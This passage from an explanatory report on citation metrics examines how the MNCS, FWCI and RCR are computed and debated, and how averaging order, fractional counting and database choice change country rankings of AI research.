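Opthof and Leydesdorff obtained data from an evaluation of 232 scientists at the Academic Medical Center in Amsterdam. One was a professor of biomedical engineering with 65 papers, some in little-cited engineering journals and some in highly cited medical ones. The evaluation gave these papers a score of 0.58 relative to the journals they appeared in, well below average. Using later citation data that included self-citations, Opthof and Leydesdorff got 0.71 with CWTS's method and 0.91 with the average of ratios. The 0.91 did not differ significantly from 1.0. Two other scientists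 had tied at 1.00 in the evaluation, in 117th and 118th place. Their averages of ratios were 1.50 and 0.93.

Moed, the old indicator's main author, who had since moved to Elsevier, defended it. *CWTS crown indicator measures citation impact of a research group's publication oeuvre* (Moed, 2010) argues that a research group's papers belong to one programme and that other researchers cite a few of them as "flags" for the whole, so it should not matter which papers receive the citations. On this view, two papers with 50 citations each are as good as ten with 10 each.

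This view is reasonable for a laboratory, but a country has many research programmes. Moed doubted that one index made much sense even for a university, and preferred separate figures for each field. Moed also pointed out that the two orders of averaging give the same result within a single field.

Van Raan, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2010) replied for CWTS in *Rivals for the crown*, accepting part of one of Opthof and Leydesdorff's three arguments.

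- Opthof and Leydesdorff said that the old method broke the rule that division comes before addition. Van Raan and colleagues answered that this rule is a convention for reading formulas and does not determine which formula to use. They were right about this.
- Opthof and Leydesdorff said that only an average of ratios allows tests of statistical significance. Van Raan and colleagues replied that such tests exist for both methods and that CWTS had often used one.
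- Opthof and Leydesdorff said that all papers should count equally. Van Raan and colleagues agreed that papers from different *fields* should. They did not agree for letters, which take less work than articles, or for very recent papers, whose impact nobody can yet measure accurately.

Van Raan and colleagues also compared the two methods for 204 of the Amsterdam researchers, normalising by field. They found no clear evidence that the old method systematically underrated researchers near the bottom. Even so, CWTS adopted the average of ratios. For whole countries, the change made little difference in practice.

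In *Remaining problems with the "New Crown Indicator" (MNCS) of the CWTS* (2010), the critics Leydesdorff and Opthof accepted the new order of averaging but still objected to defining fields by journal categories and to using a mean at all. In *Revisiting Relative Indicators and Provisional Truths* (2018), critics of CWTS recalled their concern that it had moved to its new indicator too fast and without enough debate. According to Waltman, most specialists now seem to prefer the average of ratios, though Gómez-Déniz and Dorta-González (2024), in *A field- and time-normalized Bayesian approach*, still report no consensus.

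### Consistency, and why the MNCS is the only choice of its kind

Waltman and colleagues gave a further reason for the change, a property they call consistency. Adding the same paper to two sets with equal numbers of papers should not change which set has the higher score.

The ratio of averages fails this test. Suppose one set contains a single paper with 3 citations and 1 expected, and the other a single paper with 12 citations and 6 expected. The first set has the higher ratio, 3 against 2. If a paper with no citations and 2 expected is added to both sets, the ratios fall to 1 and 1.5, which reverses their order.

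| | Set with (3, 1) | Set with (12, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of averages before | 3 / 1 = 3 | 12 / 6 = 2 |
| Ratio of averages after | 3 / 3 = 1 | 12 / 8 = 1.5 |
| Average of ratios before | 3 | 2 |
| Average of ratios after | (3 + 0) / 2 = 1.5 | (2 + 0) / 2 = 1 |

Under the ratio of averages, adding the same uncited paper to both sets moves the first set below the second. This cannot happen with an average of ratios, because the new paper adds the same amount to both totals and the sets remain equal in size.

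An indicator has "homogeneous normalisation" if, whenever all the papers belong to one field, it equals their average citations divided by that field's expected citations. Both orders of averaging have this property, but the MNCS is provably the only indicator of average performance that has both homogeneous normalisation and consistency.

The proof starts with any indicator that has both properties and any set of n papers. Homogeneous normalisation lets us construct a stand-in set of n identical papers, all in one field, with the same score as the original set. By consistency, the two scores stay equal if we add the same new paper to both sets. Consistency also lets us replace the new paper in the stand-in set with one from the stand-in's field that has the same score. The stand-in set is then all in one field, so its score is a plain average. The original set, with the new paper added,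 must have the same score, which is (n × old score + score of new paper) / (n + 1). Building up a set one paper at a time in this way always produces the MNCS.

*Field normalization of scientometric indicators* (2018) lists the MNCS, FWCI and the category normalised citation impact in Clarivate's InCites among the names for the same kind of average, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the MNCS to FWCI.

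Consistency is also less useful for comparing countries than it seems, because it covers only sets of equal size. Suppose a small country has 100 papers averaging 1.2 and a large one has 10,000 averaging 1.1. If each adds 100 uncited papers, the small country's average falls to 0.60 and the large one's only to 1.09. This can happen with any average. Hutchins and colleagues prove a similar property for the RCR. Adding uncited papers does not change the order of two groups if they are the same size and gain the same number, or if they differ in size and gain the same proportion.

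### When normalising cannot change the order of countries

Under homogeneous normalisation, an AI ranking puts countries in the same order as their average citations if every paper has the same field, year and document type. Every paper then has the same expected citations, so a country's score is its average citations divided by that number. Suppose country P averages 12 citations a paper and country Q averages 9. If the expected number is 8, they score 1.50 and 1.13. If it is 6, they score 2.00 and 1.50. In both cases P's score is a third higher than Q's, as its average citations are.

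So if two analysts both use means, and both treat AI as a single field in a single year, they can disagree about the benchmark and still rank the countries identically. When their rankings do differ, the cause must be one of these:

- **Mixed fields.** Suppose P's papers are all on computer vision and average 20 citations, while Q's are all on learning theory and average 12. Treating both topics as one field with 16 expected citations gives P 1.25 and Q 0.75. Separating them, with 24 expected citations for vision and 8 for theory, gives P 0.83 and Q 1.50. The order reverses without a single citation changing.
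- **Mixed years or document types.** A country with mostly recent papers looks weak against an average taken over several years and may look strong against papers of the same age. Conference papers and journal articles raise the same problem.
- **Different data.** The databases may hold different papers or record different citations to them, and the analysts may count citations over different periods.
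- **Different credit.** One analyst may use full counting and the other fractional counting.

The RCR almost never meets the condition, because two AI papers from the same year will usually have different expected rates. The RCR can therefore change the order of countries on a set of papers that another indicator would place in one field.

The argument also applies only to means. A median or a top-10% share can rank the same countries differently, even within one field and one year, because it depends on a different part of the distribution.

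### How one paper can move an average

Suppose a university has 1,000 AI papers with an average score of 1.0. Replacing one paper that scores 1 with a landmark that scores 500 would raise the average to about 1.5, without changing the other 999 papers or the median. In general, replacing a paper that scores 1 with one that scores s raises the average of n papers by (s − 1) / n, so the same landmark would raise the average of a country with 100,000 papers by only about 0.005.

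A new paper can get a high score with few citations. In their companion study of real data, Waltman and colleagues list the 15 papers of a Dutch chemistry group evaluated for 1991 to 2000. One 1999 paper had 5 citations when about 0.45 were expected, so it scored 11.03. A 1997 paper with 21 citations, against 3.57 expected, scored only 5.89. Three papers from 1999 supplied about two thirds of the total of the group's scores. By my arithmetic from the listed figures, the average of ratios is about 3.1 and the ratio of averages is about 1.7.

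The ratio of averages is lower because it gives little weight to papers with few expected citations.

The University of Göttingen is the best-known case. In 2008 one of its researchers published an article that had 3,489 citations by the end of that year. The university's MNCS for 2001 to 2008 was 1.66, while its ratio of averages was 1.06. When Waltman and colleagues left out papers from 2008, the MNCS fell to 1.10. The 365 universities in their comparison averaged about 15,000 papers each. At a university of that size, one article would need a score of about 8,400 to raise the MNCS from 1.10 to 1.66. With an expected citation count of 0.4, an article with 3,489 citations would score about 8,700.

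Country rankings based on recent AI papers carry the same risk, especially for small countries. Researchers can adopt and cite a new model or dataset within months, while most papers of the same age still have no citations.

### Why authors' scores are the least reliable

Authors have few papers, so chance has a large effect on their averages. A rough calculation shows how large. Suppose normalised scores follow the lognormal curve described earlier, with a variance of 1.3 on the logarithmic scale. The standard deviation of the scores is then about 1.6 times their mean. For a set of papers whose true average is 1.0, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × 1.63 / √n:

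| Number of papers | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|
| 20 | ± 0.72 |
| 50 | ± 0.45 |
| 200 | ± 0.23 |
| 1,000 | ± 0.10 |
| 10,000 | ± 0.03 |

An author with 50 papers could score from about 0.55 to 1.45 by luck alone. Luck affects the average less for a country with 200 AI papers, but a gap of 0.2 between two such countries could still easily be due to luck. These margins are probably too small, since they leave out the extreme scores of very recent papers.

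The Amsterdam scientists had a median of 41 papers each. For one with 23 papers, Opthof and Leydesdorff calculated an average of 2.03 with a standard error of 0.55, so the 95% margin would be about ± 1.1. The two scientists who had tied at 1.00 and whose averages were then 1.50 and 0.93 did not differ significantly from each other or from the world average.

Van Raan and colleagues found an even clearer example among the same scientists, a researcher with 53 papers and 349 citations who scored 0.78 on the ratio of averages but 1.28 on the average of ratios. Most of the gap came from three papers published in 2006, the last year of the evaluation. They had 10 citations between them, and their scores averaged more than 8, enough to add about 0.45 to an average over 53 papers. When van Raan and colleagues counted citations for two more years, many of the most extreme cases disappeared.

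Waltman and van Eck question whether field-normalised indicators are accurate enough for individual researchers and small groups. Abramo and D'Angelo (2016), in *A farewell to the MNCS and like size-independent indicators*, object to every indicator that divides by the number of papers, at any level. An author's average falls whenever they add a paper that scores below it. Adding up the scores would reward the extra work, which seems fairer when comparing authors who had the same time and money. For countries, though, a total mostly measures size.

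### Averaging RCRs

The RCR of a group of papers is the average of the papers' RCRs, so everything above about skew and small numbers applies to it. It also has problems of its own.

NIH's iCite tool reports both the mean and the median RCR. NIH's *How should RCR values be interpreted* gives the example of 100 papers, one with an RCR of 101 and the rest with an RCR of 1, which have a mean of 2 and a median of 1. Real portfolios can also have a mean well above the median. Hutchins and colleagues compared 87 articles from NIH's Human Microbiome Project with 2,267 other articles on the same subject. The project's articles had a mean RCR of 2.30 and a median of 1.06, while the others had a mean of 1.23 and a median of 0.74. The project's mean was 87% higher than that of the other articles, and its median was 43% higher.

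iCite makes this worse by setting 1.0 at the median RCR of NIH-funded papers, not the mean. A country whose papers had the same RCR distribution as NIH's would have a mean RCR of about 1.8, and comparing that mean with 1.0 would wrongly suggest that the country was far ahead of NIH.

Papers without an RCR, mostly recent ones with fewer than five citations, cause a different error. Suppose a country has ten papers from last year. Two have reached five citations and have RCRs of 3, and the other eight have no score. The country's average is 3.0. If the unscored papers deserved 0.3 each, the true average would be 0.84. Janssens and colleagues warned that leaving out unscored papers overestimates the average RCR. The bias should be largest where a large share of the papers is new, as in countries whose AI output is growing quickly.

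iCite also counts only citations from papers in PubMed, according to NIH. An AI method with thousands of citations in computer science and a handful in medicine gets credit only for the handful.

### Remedies and their costs

Dropping the latest year is the simplest remedy, and it fixed the Göttingen score. But it would not have helped the Dutch chemistry group, whose extreme scores came from the second-latest year. Without its one paper from 2000, the group's average would have risen to about 3.3. Dropping more years makes the scores steadier but also more out of date, which is a serious drawback in AI.

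Confidence intervals show how uncertain a score is without changing it. *Normalization, CWTS indicators, and the Leiden Rankings* (2010) criticizes CWTS for never having put error bars in its graphs. According to *The Accuracy of Confidence Intervals for Field Normalised Indicators* (2017), there is no general formula for the MNCS's confidence interval if citations are roughly lognormal. Analysts can instead use bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the set of papers, allowing repeats, and measuring how much the average varies.

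What the interval describes is also unclear, since a ranking usually includes all of a country's papers in the database and not a sample. *Confidence intervals for normalised citation counts* (2017) treats the papers as evidence of an underlying capability, so the interval covers the scores that could be expected for papers the country produced under similar conditions. Even then, the interval does not account for errors in the choice of database or field.

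Another option is to shrink the extreme values. *Three practical field normalised alternative indicator formulae for research evaluation* (2016) proposes replacing each citation count c with its natural logarithm, ln(1 + c), both for the paper and for the average of its field. On this scale, a paper with 3,489 citations counts for about 3.4 times as much as one with 10, instead of 349 times. The transformed counts are close to a normal distribution, so the standard formulas for confidence intervals work. The drawback is that a score of 2 no longer means twice the expected citations, and a country gets little extra credit for a breakthrough.

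A simulation study, *The precision of the arithmetic mean, geometric mean and percentiles* (2015), recommends the geometric mean, which also works by averaging logarithms, for comparing nations within one field. The share of papers in the top 50% was almost as precise and is easier to explain to policymakers. Both results assume that every country's citations are lognormally distributed. A small country with one excellent research group might not fit that pattern, and could excel only in its share of papers in the top 1%.

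Percentiles avoid averaging citations. Leydesdorff, Bornmann and colleagues (2011), in *Turning the tables in citation analysis one more time*, rank each paper within its reference set and average the ranks. In one version they use six classes from the US National Science Foundation, giving 1 point to a paper in the bottom half and 6 points to one in the top 1%. A typical set of papers averages 1.91. The analyst chooses the weights. A paper in the 78th percentile counts twice as much as one in the 39th with 100 ranks, and three times as much with the six classes.

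*The misuse of the nonlinear field normalization method* (Wang, 2023) argues against adding or averaging nonlinearly normalized scores such as percentiles, because the effect of one more citation on the score depends on how many citations the paper already has. In a hypothetical field of 52 papers, going from 0 citations to 1 raises a paper's percentile by 15.4 points, while going from 42 to 43 raises it by 1.9. The percentiles of four papers with one citation each add up to 131, more than the 100 for a single paper with 200 citations.

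The example is a strong objection to adding up scores but a weaker one to averaging them, because the four papers average 33 and the famous one scores 100. Wang also assumes that every citation in a field should count the same, which supporters of percentiles dispute. The logarithmic score fails Wang's test too, while the MNCS and the RCR pass, so the indicators that pass are the ones most affected by extreme papers.

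The top-10% share counts every paper in the top tenth equally, and it is easier to defend because it is only a proportion. But many papers in a field have the same number of citations, so analysts need a rule for ties at the threshold.

Leydesdorff and Opthof suggested keeping the abbreviation MNCS but letting the M stand for "median". This would stop extreme papers from dominating the score, but in little-cited fields more than half of the recent papers may have no citations, and the median would then be zero for nearly every country.

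Gómez-Déniz and Dorta-González take a Bayesian approach, which starts from what is typical of a field and adjusts as evidence comes in. They estimate a paper's citation rate as (α + x) / (β + t), where x is the number of citations over t years and α / β is the field's typical rate. If α = 0.9 and β = 2, the typical rate is 0.45 citations a year. A paper with five citations in one year then has an estimated rate of 5.9 / 3 = 1.97, or about 4.4 times the typical rate, while a simple ratio of five to 0.45 gives about 11 times. The estimate moves closer to the paper's own rate as the years pass. However, somebody has to choose α and β, and readers would find the result harder to check than a simple ratio.

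*Critical rationalism and the search for standard (field-normalized) indicators in bibliometrics* (2018) describes means as "scarcely appropriate" for citation data, but says many bibliometricians who know this still use them because they are the standard in the field.

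## What happens when the indicators are recalculated on the same publications

To see how much a change of rule affects country rankings, researchers take a fixed set of real papers, change one rule and recalculate the scores. They have tested the order of averaging, the credit for joint papers, the choice between RCR and the other indicators, and the choice of database. These tests used papers from all of science or from biomedicine. Nobody appears to have run one on AI papers alone, so applying the results to AI requires inference.

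### The order of averaging

Waltman and colleagues compared CWTS's old ratio of averages with the MNCS for the 58 countries with the most papers in Web of Science, using papers from 2001 to 2008 and citations up to the end of 2008. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.99, where 1 would mean the countries came in the same order. The same ten countries led on both measures.

| Country | Ratio of averages | Rank | MNCS | Rank |
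|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 1.43 | 1 | 1.47 | 1 |
| United States | 1.38 | 2 | 1.39 | 2 |
| Netherlands | 1.34 | 3 | 1.37 | 4 |
| Denmark | 1.31 | 4 | 1.37 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 1.27 | 5 | 1.29 | 5 |
| Ireland | 1.23 | 6 | 1.20 | 9 |
| Canada | 1.22 | 7 | 1.21 | 8 |
| Belgium | 1.21 | 8 | 1.22 | 7 |
| Sweden | 1.20 | 9 | 1.24 | 6 |
| Norway | 1.18 | 10 | 1.19 | 10 |

Denmark and the Netherlands swap places, although their MNCS values are equal to two decimals. Ireland drops three places and Sweden gains three, but the countries from sixth to ninth place are within 0.04 of one another on either measure, so very small changes can reorder them. When Waltman and colleagues left out papers with less than a year to collect citations, the Netherlands moved back ahead of Denmark and little else changed.

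The indicators agreed less closely for smaller units. For 158 Dutch research groups in chemistry and chemical engineering, the rank correlation was 0.89, rising to 0.95 when the newest papers were excluded. The groups averaged 131 papers each and the countries about 154,500, so a few extreme scores affect a group's result much more than a country's.

This is a reason for caution about AI, because the 58 countries were judged on everything they published in eight years, and a country's AI output is far smaller. Switzerland, for example, had only 1,685 AI papers in the five years that Times Higher Education examined, which is closer to the output of the Dutch groups than to that of the 58 countries. However, AI papers probably differ less in their expected citations than papers from all of science, so the two orders of averaging should give closer results. The newest AI papers would be the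 main source of disagreement.

### Seven ways to credit a joint paper

Waltman and van Eck calculated the MNCS of the 25 countries with the most papers seven times, changing only the share of credit each country received for a joint paper. They used about 2.4 million Web of Science articles and reviews from 2009 and 2010 and counted four years of citations.

Suppose a paper has five authors with addresses in three countries. The first two authors work at one organisation in country 1, and the second lists two addresses there. The third and fourth authors share an address in country 2, and the fourth is the corresponding author. The fifth author lists one address at another organisation in country 2 and one in country 3.

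| Method | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fractional, by country | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Fractional, by organisation | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Fractional, by address | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Fractional, by author | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| First author only | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Corresponding author only | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The seven methods give very different results for a single paper, but over a country's whole output all except full counting give similar results. The table shows the MNCS of twelve of the 25 countries under four of the methods. The last column shows how much a country's number of papers falls when fractional counting by address replaces full counting.

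| Country | Full | By author | By country | First author | Fall in papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 1.57 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 42% |
| Netherlands | 1.54 | 1.36 | 1.37 | 1.38 | 33% |
| Denmark | 1.52 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.29 | 37% |
| England | 1.42 | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.30 | 32% |
| Sweden | 1.38 | 1.13 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 36% |
| United States | 1.34 | 1.31 | 1.29 | 1.32 | 16% |
| Germany | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 29% |
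| Israel | 1.16 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 27% |
| China | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 12% |
| Japan | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 14% |
| Iran | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 10% |
| Russia | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 19% |

England scores 1.42 and the United States 1.34 under full counting, but when authors share the credit, England scores 1.28 and the United States 1.31. This change moves the United States from eighth to third among the 25 countries and Sweden from seventh to ninth. Israel, Italy and Spain go from above the world average to slightly below it, and China stays 16th. Web of Science treats England and Scotland as separate countries, so part of England's fall comes from collaboration within the United Kingdom.

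The six alternatives to full counting differ from one another by at most 0.04 for any country, so the choice among them matters little. Under full counting, replacing the MNCS with the top-10% share moves none of the first eight countries by more than one place.

The rank correlation between full counting and counting by author, calculated from the 25 scores, is about 0.98, nearly as high as the 0.99 for changing the order of averaging. But the United States moves five places between the two counting methods. The correlation across a whole list can be high even when one country's rank changes a lot, and in comparisons of AI research that country is often the one readers care about.

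### Why full counting raises the scores

In the hypothetical four-paper world, both countries scored above the world average under full counting because the joint paper was the most cited. Their scores average 1.20 instead of 1 when weighted by each country's number of papers.

Waltman and van Eck call the extra 0.20 the full counting bonus. It arises only when some papers involve more countries than others and the papers involving more countries also get more citations. Both conditions hold in most of science, but to different degrees.

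| Field | Full counting bonus for countries (MNCS) |
|---|---|
| Biomedical and health sciences | 16.7% |
| Life and earth sciences | 12.7% |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 10.8% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 6.9% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 5.6% |
| All fields | 12.6% |

The bonus can be very large in narrower fields, such as general and internal medicine (89%) and nuclear physics (70%). Under full counting, therefore, a score of 1.10 is below average for a country's biomedical papers but above average for its papers in mathematics and computer science, even though both scores are meant to be adjusted for field. AI papers appear in both areas. If the same pattern holds for them, full counting favours a country that specialises in medical AI over one that specialises in learning theory.

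The bonus has also grown over time, because the share of papers with authors in more than one country rose from 4.6% in 1981 to 21.5% in 2010. Waltman and van Eck give the example of a country whose full-counting MNCS rises from 1.02 in 1981 to 1.14 in 2010, even though the country was close to the average of all countries in both years.

Small countries with many foreign co-authors gain the most from receiving full credit for international papers. Switzerland loses about 42% of its credit when countries share credit for these papers, while the United States loses 16%. American researchers can find many of their collaborators at home, and a paper by researchers in Boston and Seattle doesn't count as international. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since Iran, Taiwan and Turkey publish far less than the United States but depend even less on international papers.

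Russia lost only 19% of its papers, but its score fell by about a third, from 0.50 to 0.34. That can happen only if its joint papers scored far higher than its purely Russian ones. Full counting gave Russia all the credit for joint papers, most of which had strong foreign partners.

Defenders of full counting object that fractional counting's equal shares are arbitrary, because authors rarely contribute equally. Waltman and van Eck reply that such errors should mostly cancel out over thousands of papers, and that full counting also gives every co-author the same weight. To the objection that fractional counting discourages collaboration, they reply that it is neutral, that full counting rewards collaboration twice, and that anyone who wants to measure collaboration should do so separately. This seems right for countries. For individual researchers, who may reasonably feel that a joint paper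 is fully theirs, they accept that there are good arguments on both sides.

Some economists and bibliometricians use a compromise called multiplicative counting. Each country gets full credit for a joint paper, but the paper also counts once for each country in the field's average. In the imaginary world of four papers with 3, 6, 1 and 10 citations, the joint paper with 10 citations would count twice, which would raise the average from 5 to 6 and correct the benchmark. Country A's score would fall from 1.27 to 1.06, and country B's from 1.10 to 0.92. But within one field and year, the method divides every full-counting score by the same number, so the order of the countries stays the same and collaborative countries keep their advantage.

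### Fractional counting with FWCI

FWCI can be fractional as well. Wagner, Whetsell and colleagues (2018), in *Openness and Impact of Leading Scientific Countries*, worked with a data scientist at Elsevier to calculate a fractional version from Scopus papers published in 2013, with five years of citations. Each paper's score is multiplied by f, the share of its authors who work in the country, and the total is divided by the sum of the shares:

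fractional FWCI = (f₁ × c₁/e₁ + … + fₙ × cₙ/eₙ) / (f₁ + … + fₙ)

An FWCI with fractional counting by author is calculated the same way as an MNCS with the same counting. It is therefore closer in method to that MNCS than to an FWCI with full counting, even though the two FWCIs share a name.

Wagner and colleagues used this score to study whether countries benefit from international research. Across 35 countries with strong research systems, the fractional FWCI correlated at 0.77 with the share of a country's papers that had foreign co-authors. They also built an "openness" index from that share and three measures of how often researchers move between countries. In a regression that controlled for government research spending and number of papers, a country one standard deviation higher on openness had an impact score 0.78 standard deviations higher. Switzerland, Singapore, the Netherlands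 and Denmark were high on both openness and impact. China, Japan, Russia and Turkey were low on both, and the United States had high impact with only modest openness.

Fractional counting stops several countries from each counting the same paper in full, but it does not remove the link between collaboration and citations. A country with many well-cited joint papers still has a higher average than it would without them. Whether that higher average is deserved depends on why joint papers are cited more. Collaboration may improve the work, or the best researchers may attract the most foreign partners. Wagner and colleagues had data for only one year and say they cannot tell whether collaboration or quality comes first.

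The result also depended on how fields were combined. When scores were calculated field by field and then added up, papers that Scopus places in several fields counted more than once, and the countries' scores came out higher. The correlations were similar either way.

### Joint AI papers by China and the United States

The only direct evidence about AI concerns collaboration between China and the United States, the two largest producers of AI research. In *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2023) analysed about 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021. The papers came from Microsoft Academic Graph, the discontinued database from which OpenAlex grew. They assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who in many fields heads the laboratory, and counted the citations it received in its first two years.

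Joint papers have more authors and come from stronger institutions, which would skew a simple comparison with other papers. AlShebli and colleagues therefore matched each joint paper with papers from the same year that had the same team size and last-author affiliation, but no co-author from the other country. Chinese-led papers with American co-authors had more citations than their matches throughout the period. American-led papers with Chinese co-authors had no advantage in the first decade but a significant one in the last five years.

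The result survived several checks:

- They compared papers by the same last author, so that a talented laboratory head could not explain the difference.
- They counted citations over five years instead of two.
- They left out citations from the home country, in case researchers were citing compatriots to raise their standing.
- They repeated the matching in seven other fields of computer science, including algorithms, databases and computer security. The advantage of joint papers was larger in AI than in any of them.

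Chinese-led papers did even better with partners in India, South Korea, Australia, the United Kingdom or Canada than with American partners.

AlShebli and colleagues found that the citation advantage of joint papers was larger in AI than in the rest of computer science, so the 6.9% bonus for mathematics and computer science may well be too low for AI. They did not recalculate country scores under different rules. Their method assigns each joint paper to one country only, while full counting credits it in full to both. Full counting probably helps China slightly more than the United States, because joint papers exceed China's average by more. In the data for all of science, dropping full counting lowered China's score by 0.07 and the United States' by 0.03.

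These joint papers are still a small fraction of either country's output, so the effect on the two largest countries should be modest. It could be much larger for a small country whose researchers write most of their AI papers with foreign partners. The data end in 2021, before the boom in large language models, and contain no papers in Mandarin or Cantonese.

### RCR against MNCS

The RCR and the MNCS mostly agree for biomedical papers, even though they define a paper's field differently and use different benchmarks and databases.

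*An empirical attempt to study a new field-normalized bibliometric indicator* (Bornmann and Haunschild, 2015) compared RCR and MNCS on about 16,500 papers from 1996 to 2012. The papers came from F1000Prime, a service in which senior biomedical researchers recommend papers and rate them good, very good or exceptional, and each had at least two ratings. The rank correlation between RCR and MNCS was 0.88. Both correlated much more weakly with the experts' average ratings, at 0.29 for RCR and 0.25 for MNCS. Raw citations over three years also reached 0.25, so in this sample normalising by field barely improved agreement with the experts.

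Hutchins and colleagues had reported a higher correlation of 0.44 between RCRs and F1000 ratings for 2,193 NIH-funded papers from 2009, but they added up each paper's ratings instead of averaging them. A paper that many experts recommended therefore scored high even if each rating was ordinary, and such papers are likely to be well known and well cited. When Bornmann and Haunschild also added up the ratings, the correlations for the normalised indicators rose slightly, to between 0.27 and 0.38. The rest of the gap could come from Hutchins and colleagues' narrower choice of papers.

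A larger study gave similar results. Bornmann, Tekles and Leydesdorff (2019), in *How well does I3 perform for impact measurement*, compared 15 indicators on 28,063 F1000Prime papers from 2000 to 2015. They found a rank correlation of 0.92 between RCR and MNCS. They also sorted the papers into four classes by total rating.

| Class | Papers | Mean MNCS | Mean RCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest ratings) | 12,596 | 3.18 | 3.72 |
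| 2 | 10,334 | 3.68 | 4.15 |
| 3 | 3,737 | 5.60 | 6.42 |
| 4 (highest ratings) | 1,396 | 9.92 | 11.54 |

The top class scores 3.1 times as high as the bottom class on both indicators, so neither separates them better. The RCR is 13% to 17% higher than the other indicator in every class, which would not affect a ranking. Bornmann and colleagues found that how a field was defined made little difference to how well an indicator separated the classes, and that the choice of statistic mattered more. The share of papers in the top 1% separated the classes best, raw citations over three years came second, and average percentiles did poorly.

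These results are weak evidence about ordinary papers. Even the lowest class has a mean MNCS of 3.18, about three times the world average, because experts recommend only papers that impress them. The experts may also know the citation counts when they choose. A known weakness of the RCR is that a new citation can lower a paper's score. Bornmann and Haunschild suspected that this rarely happened in their data because biomedical papers get most of their citations from biomedicine. The pattern could be different for AI papers, many of which are not in PubMed. Neither study compared countries.

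### RCR against FWCI

Calculating the RCR from another database is a way around the limits of PubMed. In *Comparison of two article-level, field-independent citation metrics*, Purkayastha, Palmaro and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the RCR in Scopus, extended it to all subjects and compared it with FWCI. The two indicators correlated strongly for universities, but for single articles the strength of the correlation varied between areas of research.

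Bornmann and colleagues quote Purkayastha and colleagues as concluding that FWCI and RCR can be used interchangeably for both articles and universities. The evidence is stronger for universities, since the correlation for articles depended on the subject. Purkayastha and colleagues worked for Elsevier, which sells access to FWCI and has a commercial interest in its standing, so an independent repetition would be useful.

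The version of the RCR that Purkayastha and colleagues built covers far more papers and citations than NIH's, so its agreement with FWCI does not show that the scores in iCite agree with those in SciVal. If those scores disagree for AI papers, the cause could be PubMed's coverage rather than the RCR's definition of a field.

### The same papers in different databases

Changing the database alters several of these inputs at once. Scores for the same paper can differ enough that Maastricht University Library's *Normalized citation indicators* explains to researchers why their FWCI doesn't match its Web of Science counterpart.

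In *How similar are field-normalized citation impact scores*, Scheidsteger, Haunschild and Bornmann (2025) scored 334,511 papers that 48 large German universities published from 2013 to 2017. They scored each paper in Web of Science, Scopus, OpenAlex and Dimensions, another commercial database, using each database's own fields and document types. The scores of single papers agreed strongly overall, but the universities' MNCS values agreed poorly. Scheidsteger and colleagues advise against comparing universities with scores from different databases.

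It seems odd that averages should agree less than the papers that make them up, since errors usually cancel out in an average. The explanation probably lies in how they measured agreement. They used Lin's concordance coefficient, which is 1 only if two sets of scores are identical, not merely in the same order:

concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance₁ + variance₂ + (mean₁ − mean₂)²)

Suppose five universities score 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 in one database, and each scores exactly 0.3 more in another. The order is identical, so the rank correlation is 1. Each variance is 0.02 and the squared difference between the means is 0.09, so the concordance is 0.04 / 0.13 = 0.31. Scores for single papers vary much more, and with a standard deviation of 1.6, the same shift would leave the concordance at about 0.98. A uniform shift between databases therefore lowers concordance much more for universities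 than for papers, without changing any university's rank.

So a low concordance does not by itself show that the rankings differ. The same is true for countries, whose averages also lie close together. One country's score in one database should not be compared with another country's score in a different database, but the complete rankings from the two databases might still agree.

Scores will probably shift between databases because they classify documents differently. Scopus and Web of Science separate letters and editorials from articles, while Dimensions and OpenAlex counted many of them as articles when Scheidsteger and colleagues collected their data in early 2022. Counting these little-cited items as articles raises the scores of ordinary articles. OpenAlex also had no document type for about 40% of its works from the years studied. It has changed its classifications since then, so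 the exact results may be out of date.

The shift is probably not uniform, either. *From indexation policies through citation networks to normalized citation impacts* (2021) compares 41,848 publications that appear in Web of Science, Scopus and Dimensions. German research sectors, such as universities and research institutes, scored higher in Scopus and Dimensions than in Web of Science, and applied research sectors gained the most. A country whose AI researchers mostly work on industrial applications could therefore gain more from a move to Scopus than one whose researchers mostly work on theory. Earlier work on the same German sectors, which Scheidsteger and colleagues review, found that their order hardly changed between Scopus and Web of Science. They also cite a 2009 study of information science in which the two databases ranked institutions differently but not countries.

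The closest test to AI is an earlier study by Scheidsteger and colleagues of a single computer science institute. Normalised scores from Microsoft Academic Graph agreed well with those from Web of Science.

### FWCI in SciVal and OpenAlex

The only evidence comparing the two versions of FWCI is an anecdote from Samuel Mok of the University of Twente, a mid-sized Dutch technical university, in the online discussion *Adoption of OpenAlex FwCI* (2025). Mok looked up the university's publications from 2017 to 2023 in both SciVal and OpenAlex. The average FWCI was 1.5 to 1.7 times as high in OpenAlex, and the ratio was fairly steady from year to year. OpenAlex included almost all of the publications, while SciVal was missing about 30%.

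Mok suspected that the difference came from the field classifications, since citations per paper were similar in both sources. But the SciVal fields Mok compared were clusters of three terms, whereas Elsevier calculates FWCI with journal categories. The many uncited works in OpenAlex are at least as likely an explanation. One user's check of one university can't settle this, and it is not clear whether the averages covered exactly the same papers.

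If the ratio held generally, a country with an FWCI of 1.2 in SciVal would score about 1.8 to 2.0 in OpenAlex. Comparing one country's SciVal score with another's OpenAlex score could then reverse the countries' order.

### Which scores best match judgements of quality

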